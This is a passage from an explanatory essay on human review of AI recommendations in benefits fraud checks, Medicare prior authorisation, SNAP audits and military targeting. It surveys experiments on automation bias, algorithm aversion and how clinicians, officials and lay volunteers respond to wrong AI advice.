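Whether 21% is a good result depends on how many claims are wrong overall. In the example, 10,000 random reviews would find about 500 wrong claims, so the model finds roughly four times as many. But when the DWP checked a random sample of cases for its 2024-25 fraud and error statistics, 24% were incorrect. At that rate, 10,000 random reviews would find 2,400 wrong claims, slightly more than the model.

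The DWP says the two exercises aren't closely comparable, because the targeted reviews look for larger errors while the random sample counts anything above 10p. An earlier DWP analysis also concluded that targeting finds more error, by around 12 percentage points. These figures are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly what each one counts. The fairest test of the new model would give the same reviewers a mix of flagged and randomly chosen claims, without telling them which were which, and have them apply the same definition of an error to both.

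Random reviews are also the most direct way to estimate how much a model misses. In the example, about 3.2% of the unflagged claims are wrong, so a random check of 1,000 of them should find about 32 errors. An agency that examines only flagged claims can calculate what share of its flags are right, but it can't tell whether it is missing 300 wrong claims or 30,000. If it then retrains the model on the results, the model learns mostly about the kinds of claim it already selects.

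These checks are expensive. The DWP's contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 claims in seven months for around £42 million, or about £270 each. At that price, reviewing the 7,900 correct claims in the example would cost roughly £2.1 million, not counting the claimants' time and worry.

### Automatic approvals in Medicare

Since January 2026, Medicare's WISeR trial has required prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse. Private companies use AI to check the requests. Some requests are approved automatically, while others go to a clinician, who must review a request before the company can refuse it. This is the usual American approach to insurance denials.

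Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients have found the trial full of red tape and some call it "horrendous". For years, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma has driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an injection for his back pain. In February he arrived and learned that he now needed approval first. He got the injection about a month later, after a second trip. When his clinic asked him to come in again just to fill out a form about how he felt, he didn't go.

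Federal health officials reply that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, and that the programme will protect patients from unsafe or unnecessary care. Any system of approval in advance causes some delay, with or without AI, and the farmer's account doesn't show that software misjudged his request. But it does show a problem that a count of refusals would miss. If a patient gives up before his clinic has submitted the paperwork, no clinician reviews the case and no one records a denial.

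The errors that escape human review under WISeR should differ from those of a fraud model in a benefits office. Because clear requests pass automatically, they are mostly approvals of care that the patient didn't need. Those approvals cost public money and can occasionally harm the patient, but they don't leave anyone untreated. WISeR requires a clinician's review before any refusal, which directs human attention to wrongful refusals, the error that patients fear most.

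However, Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so a company can gain by sending more requests to a clinician, who might refuse them. The clinician doesn't set the criteria for automatic approval.

### A rule for deferral

An organisation can decide which cases to defer to a person by comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the machine's chance of being right about a case, *C* the cost of an error, *h* the chance that the human reviewer makes an error, and *r* the cost of the review. If the machine decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If a person decides, it is *hC* + *r*, because the reviewer may also be wrong and her time costs money. The organisation should refer the case when

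(1 − *p*)*C* > *hC* + *r*

or, after dividing both sides by *C*, when

1 − *p* > *h* + *r*/*C*.

Suppose an error costs £1,000, the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and a review costs £20. The right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.02, so the organisation should refer a case when the machine's error risk exceeds 7%. At a risk of 10%, the machine's expected cost is £100 and the reviewer's is £70, so a person should review the case. At a risk of 4%, the machine's expected cost is £40, which is less than the reviewer's £70, so the review isn't worth it.

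The threshold moves a great deal with the inputs:

| Cost of an error (*C*) | Human error rate (*h*) | Cost of review (*r*) | Refer when the machine's error risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 5% | £20 | 7% |
| £10,000 | 5% | £20 | 5.2% |
| £100 | 5% | £20 | 25% |
| £1,000 | 15% | £20 | 17% |
| £1,000 | 5% | £270 | 32% |

The last row uses roughly the price the DWP's contractor charged per review. Expensive reviews are worth paying for only when an error would be serious or the machine is very likely to be wrong.

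The value of *C* depends partly on whose losses count. A wrongful refusal might cost an insurer £100 in administration and cost the patient the equivalent of £10,000 in pain and lost work. An insurer that counts only its own loss would let the machine decide alone at an error risk of 20%, but if it also counted the patient's loss, it would refer the case at any risk above 5.2%. The formula also uses one cost for every error, although wrongly paying a claimant and wrongly refusing her cause very different harm. A more careful version would give each type of error its own probability and cost.

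An organisation may know a reviewer's average error rate, but she may be wrong more often on the cases a machine finds difficult, because these are often difficult for people too. If she is wrong on 15% of them, the threshold rises from 7% to 17%, and many of the referrals would make the expected result worse. Requesting a missing document might then help more than passing the same incomplete file to a person. The rule also assumes that the machine's output doesn't affect the reviewer's judgement, but it often does.

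### When the machine's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated. For example, the system should be right in about 90% of the cases where it gives itself a 90% chance of being right.

Suppose a model reports 96% confidence on 10,000 cases but is right on only 88% of them. With the original numbers, its stated error risk of 4% is below the 7% threshold, so no reviewer sees them and the model gets 1,200 wrong. Reviewers with a 5% error rate would have got 500 wrong. An underconfident model leads to unnecessary reviews. If it reports 90% confidence but is right 98% of the time, the expected cost per case is £70 with review and £20 without, and the reviews take time away from cases that need it.

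Calibration can also look fine overall and fail for a particular group. For example, a model might report 95% confidence for everyone but be right for 99% of younger claimants and 91% of older ones. If the two groups are the same size, average accuracy is exactly 95%, so a check of overall calibration would find nothing wrong. The error risk for older claimants is 9%, which is above the threshold, but the rule would refer none of them.

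The share of cases that a confidence threshold sends to a person can depend heavily on how the model is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tested eight reasonable configurations, which differed, for example, in whether the model was asked for its reasoning before the label. Accuracy against human coders stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for review, this flagged 0.9% of answers under one configuration and 41.0% under another.

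The score was the probability that the model gave to the most likely topic code at one point in its output. Yorke doesn't treat it as a calibrated chance of being right, and in some configurations it could be taken before the final answer. The experiment therefore isn't a fair test of the best available confidence measures. It also involved no reviewers. But it is a good warning against relying on whatever number a system produces. With accuracy near 70% and fewer than 1% of answers flagged, more than a quarter of the questions would have kept, unchecked, a label that the human coders disagreed with.

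Checking whether several runs agree also misses errors. All eight configurations gave the same label, and disagreed with the human coders, on 191 questions, or about 16%. A rule that referred only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would have missed all of these. Keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised the main configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, but this left out harder questions and didn't improve any answers. An agency that reported the higher figure would be reporting its accuracy on only the easier cases.

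### Flagging a possible error instead of a risky case

A system can also show the reviewer where to look. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, so they have a strong reason to have experienced staff check claims before paying them.

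The simulation used state audits of real SNAP cases and compared three ways to direct those checks:

- A risk model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error. Reviewers start at the top and search chosen parts of each file, such as earnings or housing costs.
- A language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Reviewers check only the flags.
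- Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

In 27 of the 49 jurisdictions studied, the estimated error rate started at 6% or more. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for the risk model and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and the risk model succeeded, the risk model typically required about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

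But Chohlas-Wood did not use a language model. He took errors that auditors had already found, assumed that AI would flag 80% of the detectable ones, and added enough false flags that 80% of all flags were right. He also assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. For a part of a file that does contain an error, those times and success rates alone make a minute spent checking a flag about three times as productive as a minute spent searching.

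The simulation's ten-minute review time may be too long. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case, while the simulation would allow twenty. He also tested faster reviews and different rates of detection and correction, and the combined method remained cheaper in most of the jurisdictions where both methods worked. The finding that the combined method is cheaper therefore looks more reliable than the sevenfold difference. The cost estimates also exclude building the system and correcting the errors that reviewers find.

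Using public data also favours all the methods, because the data exclude households that weren't eligible at all. This lowers most states' starting error rates and makes 6% easier to reach. For the two methods that involve searching files, Chohlas-Wood also picked the best set of checks in hindsight, while a real state would have to choose beforehand. The simulation doesn't measure whether checks delay payments, lead to more requests for documents or prevent wrongful refusals, so a state could reduce its payment error rate while making SNAP harder to get.

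The results depended most on which types of error AI can detect. A language model can compare a payslip with the figure a caseworker entered, but it can't find income from a job that neither the applicant nor the file mentions. In Massachusetts, flags alone did not reach the target because there were too few detectable errors. Flags alone reached the target in 14 of the 27 jurisdictions under a narrow assumption about what AI can detect, and in all 27 under a broad one.

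The combined method can also miss problems, because once a case has a flag, reviewers check the flag and don't search the rest of the file. A false flag about rent could therefore mean that nobody looks at the wages.

### A risk score without reasons

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, reviewers had too little information. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials saw an application's high risk score but no explanation for it. The model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

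An official who is told only that an application is suspicious can't check the reason, because she doesn't know whether the model flagged it for a missing invoice, a low income or a foreign passport. If she finds nothing wrong, she may conclude that she hasn't looked hard enough. If the screen listed nationality among the reasons, she could at least recognise the problem and report it.

The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had to repay large sums, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The scoring model was only one cause. Officials also read the law harshly, demanding full repayment for small mistakes, and labelled families as fraudsters on other grounds. Better explanations on the screen wouldn't have fixed those policies.

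The DWP's caseworkers are shown even less. When they review a request for a Universal Credit advance, they see neither a score nor any sign that a model was involved. This is probably safer than showing a bare score, because a caseworker who doesn't know that a request is "high risk" has less reason to presume guilt. But she also has to search the whole request with no indication of where to look.

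A specific flag, like the one in the SNAP simulation, avoids some of these problems because the reviewer can compare the wage with the payslip. This check works only if the payslip is genuine and current.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Military reviewers face the same problem but have much less chance of asking the person affected. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision because analysts couldn't watch all of it. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies.

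Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on a shared digital map. Computer-vision models mark objects that look like vehicles, weapons or buildings of interest. An analyst can compare a mark with other intelligence and turn it into a proposed target. The software then moves the proposed target through the next steps, suggests which available units and weapons could strike it, and records the approvals. According to press reports from early 2026, users could also work with Anthropic's Claude inside the system.

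People make the formal choices along this path, but most of their information comes from the map. Analysts are unlikely to examine a vehicle that the models failed to mark. If a building is mislabeled in the underlying database, everyone who opens the map sees the same error.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it, but satellite images showed that a fence had separated the two for years.

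In March 2026, American newspapers reported the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry. It found that American forces had hit the school by mistake, after officers set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

AI's part is much less certain. US forces reportedly used Maven in the campaign, and members of Congress asked whether AI had helped to select the school. But using Maven in the campaign doesn't mean that a model nominated this building. The military's preliminary findings, as reported, pointed to outdated data and didn't establish that anyone had relied on an AI output, so the claim that AI chose the school is still an allegation.

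The case matters for human oversight either way. If a building is wrongly labelled as part of a naval base, a commander can carefully weigh the military need and the risk to civilians and still approve a terrible mistake. A second approver looking at the same record would add little. A recent image could have revealed the school, and seeing the date of the last check might have prompted someone to ask for one. Software can help by comparing old records with new images, but it can also do harm by spreading an old label to more screens without its date.

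### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

Information can also be false from the start. In September 2026, CNN reported that AI-assisted intelligence about a Chinese ship had turned out to be false. A reviewer who receives only the finished report would have difficulty catching this kind of error. She can check whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts, but it may follow even if those facts are false.

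Asking for a second source helps only if that source is independent. If two sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a ship, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the second source is an AI summary of the first, that chance is still about 10%, although the analyst sees two reports that agree. To tell these situations apart, she needs to know where each statement came from and be able to open the original image, signal or document.

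## How people respond to an AI recommendation

A reviewer with the right case and accurate information can still misjudge the AI's advice, either by accepting a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one. Both mistakes have several possible causes. For example, one caseworker may accept a wrong recommendation because she never opened the file, while another may read the file, reach the right answer and then change it because the AI recommended something else.

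### Why people accept or reject advice

Suppose an AI system wrongly recommends stopping a benefits claim because of undeclared wages. The caseworker may accept the recommendation because she checks less than she would have done alone, and so misses evidence she would have recognised if she had looked. This error should become more common as the system gets more reliable, because most checks then find no mistakes. It should become less common when she has a strong reason to look. The same error can occur when the system fails to flag a problem, because a caseworker who relies on flags won't search a file that has none.

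She may also anchor on the recommendation, meaning that seeing it first pulls her own answer towards it. In this case she reads the whole file, but because she has "undeclared wages" in mind, she mistakes a transfer from her claimant's sister for pay. If she anchors, mistakes should therefore occur even after a careful check. Anchoring should mostly disappear if she writes down her own view before she sees the recommendation.

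Writing down her judgment before seeing the system's recommendation won't help a reviewer who doubts her own competence. She concludes that a claim is correct, learns that the system disagrees, and assumes that it has picked up something she missed. The EDPS notes that operators may defer in this way when a system works on specialised data and they feel unqualified to challenge it. People who doubt themselves are more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, particularly if they are novices or the case is hard.

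People can also trust an AI system too little. A caseworker who has seen the system list a claimant's child as the claimant's employer may discount its next fifty recommendations. She will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and lists it with automation bias as a risk to the radiologist's judgement. Distrust probably depends on which errors people notice, since a missed case that nobody discovers doesn't reduce their trust.

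Most experiments record only the final answer, so they can't easily separate these processes. They can also overcount bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, classed a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Under this rule, a trainee who would have made the same mistake alone also counts as biased. Distinguishing automation bias from such mistakes requires a comparison with unaided answers.

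### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

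*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that accuracy fell sharply on those 12. Very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still got fewer than half right.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), a smaller experiment on brain scans, found a sharper difference between novices and experts. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

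| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography columns compare results after correct AI suggestions with results after wrong ones, without a baseline of unaided readings. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising the score, so wrong suggestions could do less harm, relative to having no AI, than the gap implies. The brain-scan columns include unaided readings, but each percentage covers only 30 readings, so the finding of no effect on experts is uncertain.

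The type of error may also explain part of the difference. When the AI wrongly marks a harmless vessel, the expert can look at that spot and see the mistake, but she has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer.

An eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham partly supports this. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that for cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. On healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%.

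The cameras showed that readers looked slightly less at the missed cancers. Readers fixated 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47 (about 6% less often), and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56 (about 4% shorter). Sensitivity nearly halved, so less checking can hardly explain the whole drop. Many readers probably looked at the right area and judged it harmless.

The tool may also have made readers more reluctant to recall anyone. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. The tool then put three marks on the image, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and only two readers still marked anything. The low scores may have reassured them. That would reduce false alarms but also make readers miss more cancers, which is the pattern Chen's team found. The study had only ten readers, and all of them used the tool second, so its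 results suggest this explanation but don't confirm it.

### Doctors and wrong language-model advice

Language models give a reviewer a diagnosis with fluent reasons, which may be harder to doubt than a mark or a number.

In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that assessors, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the other. The adjusted difference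 was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The 14-point average loss probably understates the loss on the three flawed cases. If the score weights all six cases equally and the errors affected only those three, the loss on them averaged about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice could be even larger.

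The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. Because it had no group without AI and no untrained doctors, it can't show whether these doctors would have done better alone or whether their training helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a 2026 trial with a similar design and a newer model. In it, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained clinically significant errors. Both groups could see the flawed advice, and one also received prompts meant to make the doctors match their scrutiny of the advice to its accuracy. The trial therefore tests whether the prompts help and doesn't measure how much harm the errors do.

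*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is difficult to verify independently. This last tendency could come from self-doubt, reluctance to do difficult checks, or both.

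Inexperienced doctors also have the most to gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly improved the performance of less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. The improvement was much smaller when the lists were biased. A hospital therefore can't assume that the junior doctors who benefit most from the tool will be good at catching its mistakes.

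### The Wharton experiments

The Pakistani trial did not measure how people performed without AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania that did. The participants, who were lab volunteers and online workers, answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

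Most participants could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Participants could always enter their own answer.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with the AI assistant scored 71.0% on puzzles where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. Studies that compare only right with wrong advice, like the 2023 mammography experiment, can't separate these two effects.

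Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, so they still followed about four wrong answers in five. Access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The data may not fully support this label, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided. Some participants who seemed to follow the assistant may have thought of the same wrong answer themselves and then seen it confirmed. The 14-point drop below the unaided score is a safer measure of the harm.

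The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the assistant when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the assistant when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it didn't make them follow wrong advice more often. They followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, a small difference. The experiment also found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. Answers that ran out of time counted as incorrect, which may partly explain why people seemed to follow right advice less under the limit.

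Yet the same paper reports that time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people surrendered to a wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it. This estimate pools the three experiments and is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. The odds tripled mainly because correct overrides became rare. Under time pressure, they fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2% of the cases in which people had consulted a wrong assistant. Failed overrides, where people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one, rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. The share who followed the assistant can therefore have risen by only about 4 points.

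A reviewer who rejects a bad recommendation may still have to find a better one, which is hard in little time. In 30 seconds, a doctor may be able to suspect that the AI's diagnosis is wrong but not find the right one. A commander may be better placed in this one respect, because he can refuse a strike without correctly identifying the building.

People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so in the first experiment, but not in the second.

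### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice that arrives after a person has decided. In two experiments, more than 500 people, most of them online, controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change it, and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

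In one experiment, a robot responded at random to participants' judgements. The researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong, and had shown them pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of drone strikes so that they would take the task seriously. When the robot disagreed, participants still reversed their judgement in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

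Self-doubt explains these reversals better than anchoring or a failure to look, because participants had studied the images and answered before the robot responded. Their confidence also rose when the robot agreed and fell when it disagreed. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent trusted it more. Its appearance mattered less. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and making the robot more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

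The task encouraged self-doubt, however. Participants had only glimpsed each image and couldn't look again, so the robot's opinion was their only new information. Changing their minds would have been sensible if the robot had been reliable. A real analyst can zoom in, ask for another image or wait. The experiment is most relevant when an analyst can't do any of these things, for example because the sensor feed has been lost.

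In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) examined whether familiarity with AI changes how people use its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, an effect that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, the respondents' confidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

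This curve could worry an army that gives its analysts a one-day introduction to a targeting system, because a little familiarity may make them less cautious before they learn to spot errors. But the researchers couldn't assign people different levels of AI experience, and people who know a great deal about AI may differ in other ways, such as education. The study therefore doesn't show that training would change any one person's responses in the way the curve suggests. Its respondents were also members of the public, not military analysts.

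### Public officials and stereotypes

Automation bias looks less alarming in experiments with officials, though the term partly has a different meaning there. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

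In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants followed the algorithm's advice no more than the expert's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias. Participants might still have deferred too much to both advisers instead of checking the advice well, and patients and claimants would suffer from either kind of deference.

The second experiment also varied whether the teacher with the poor prediction appeared to belong to an ethnic minority. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched the stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, can make oversight discriminatory even if the overall override rate looks acceptable. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 100 Dutch-born and 100 foreign-born claimants, and officials clear 80 of the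 first group and 60 of the second. Officials have cleared 70% of the wrong flags overall, but twice as many foreign-born claimants as Dutch-born claimants are still wrongly flagged.

The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the publicity had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from that of other differences between officials and the public. The participants may also have recognised what the researchers were testing.

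In an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), Dutch police officers followed recommendations from a mock predictive policing system more when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers with good judgement could therefore correct a faulty system, but prejudiced officers would reject advice that might have corrected their prejudice.

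None of these participants was deciding a benefits claim. The closest real setting is probably child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers found that call workers were less likely to follow risk scores when a technical fault had made them wrong. The experiments support a concern that benefits officials may give some claimants the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. They offer less clear support for the idea that officials generally follow AI recommendations.

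### Distrust after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran the classic experiments on undue distrust of algorithms, which they called algorithm aversion. Participants made forecasts, such as how well students would do in a business school, and could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

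Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, because an error is evidence about the system's reliability. The loss is excessive when the reviewer prefers her own judgement even though it is less accurate than the system's. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and a caseworker working alone is right in 85%. If she sees the model make five mistakes in her first 100 cases and ignores it from then on, she will make about 15 mistakes in the next 100.

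Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that in structured tasks people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people who see an AI's errors don't necessarily come to distrust all its advice. Some of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each correct answer, a chance in a lottery, and immediate feedback on whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also overrode fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%.

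Participants had therefore become more selective rather than generally suspicious. Unlike Dietvorst's forecasts, the puzzles had answers that participants could work out themselves, so those who saw an error had a reason to check the next answer and were able to do so. The experiment combined money with feedback, so the money may have mattered as much as the feedback. Even with both, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its answer more often than not.

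### Where the laboratory differs from real work

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* quotes Shaw's own description of the Wharton studies as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". Their percentages shouldn't be treated as forecasts for a hospital or a benefits office, but some of the findings are likely to carry over.

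The most obvious difference between the experiments and real work is the stakes. Mistakes on test images or written cases don't kill patients or lead to lawsuits. Higher stakes should encourage people to check the AI's recommendations, as the Wharton results suggest, although that study's 20-cent incentive is much weaker than a risk to a patient's life. But higher stakes can also make reviewers defer to the AI because they fear blame for a mistaken override. Reduced checking should therefore be less common in serious work than in the laboratory, while self-doubt could be just as common or worse.

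Expertise has a more consistent effect. Experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better in both radiology experiments, and juniors were more susceptible in the wider medical literature. It seems safe to expect this pattern in practice, but even very experienced radiologists made many more mistakes when the suggested rating was wrong. Much also depends on whether the expert can check the suggestion. A targeting analyst with twenty years' experience is no better placed than a novice to judge a nomination if she can't see the data behind it.

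The frequency of errors differs greatly. In the language-model trials, half of the test cases given to doctors contained deliberate errors, and the Wharton assistant was wrong about half the time. Breast cancer is also far more common in the test sets than in ordinary screening, where well under 1% of women have it. In the eye-tracking study, two thirds of the cases had cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases to study how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists.

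Flawed recommendations do less total harm when they are rarer. If each one lowers diagnostic accuracy by 28 points, as the Pakistani trial roughly implies, the average loss is 14 points when half of the recommendations are flawed and about half a point when 2% are. Good advice in the other 98% of cases could easily outweigh that half-point loss. But patients whose cases get a flawed recommendation are no safer, and they may be less safe. Experiments on visual search have long found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and a reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. Laboratory studies could therefore exaggerate the total harm from automation bias while understating the share of errors that reviewers miss.

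Written cases also present all the facts at once, whereas in a consultation the doctor is still collecting them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI system that made suggestions while doctors talked to simulated patients. Its findings also included a sign of over-reliance. A wrong suggestion during a consultation could do harm that a written case can't reveal. A doctor who thinks too early that the problem is the stomach may never ask about the heart, so the record will contain nothing that contradicts her.

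Feedback may be the difference that matters most for public services and the military. The Wharton participants with feedback learned within seconds whether they were right. A radiologist who misses a tumour may not find out for a year, if at all. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment finds out only if the claimant challenges the decision and someone tells her the result. After a strike, there may be nobody on the ground to report that the target was wrong. Experience in these jobs can make a reviewer more confident without making her better at knowing when to trust the system.

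## Time, workload and the freedom to disagree

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 1,000 recommendations finishes in 5.6 hours. If she spends 30 minutes on each, she needs 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. An organisation that promises a human review of every recommendation therefore also has to decide how many reviewers to employ.

The number of reviewers needed is *Nt*/*H*, where *N* is the number of recommendations a day, *t* is the time each review takes and *H* is the time each reviewer can spend on reviews in a day. The table assumes that *N* is 1,000 and *H* is seven hours.

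| Time per review | Hours of work a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 72 |

New software can multiply *N* within a week, while *H* hardly changes. Unless the organisation hires people or accepts a backlog, *t* has to fall.

Some reviews need more time than others. If 950 of the recommendations take 20 seconds each and the other 50 take half an hour each, the total is about 30 hours, which five people can manage in a day. But this works only if the reviewers can tell within 20 seconds which 50 need the longer review.

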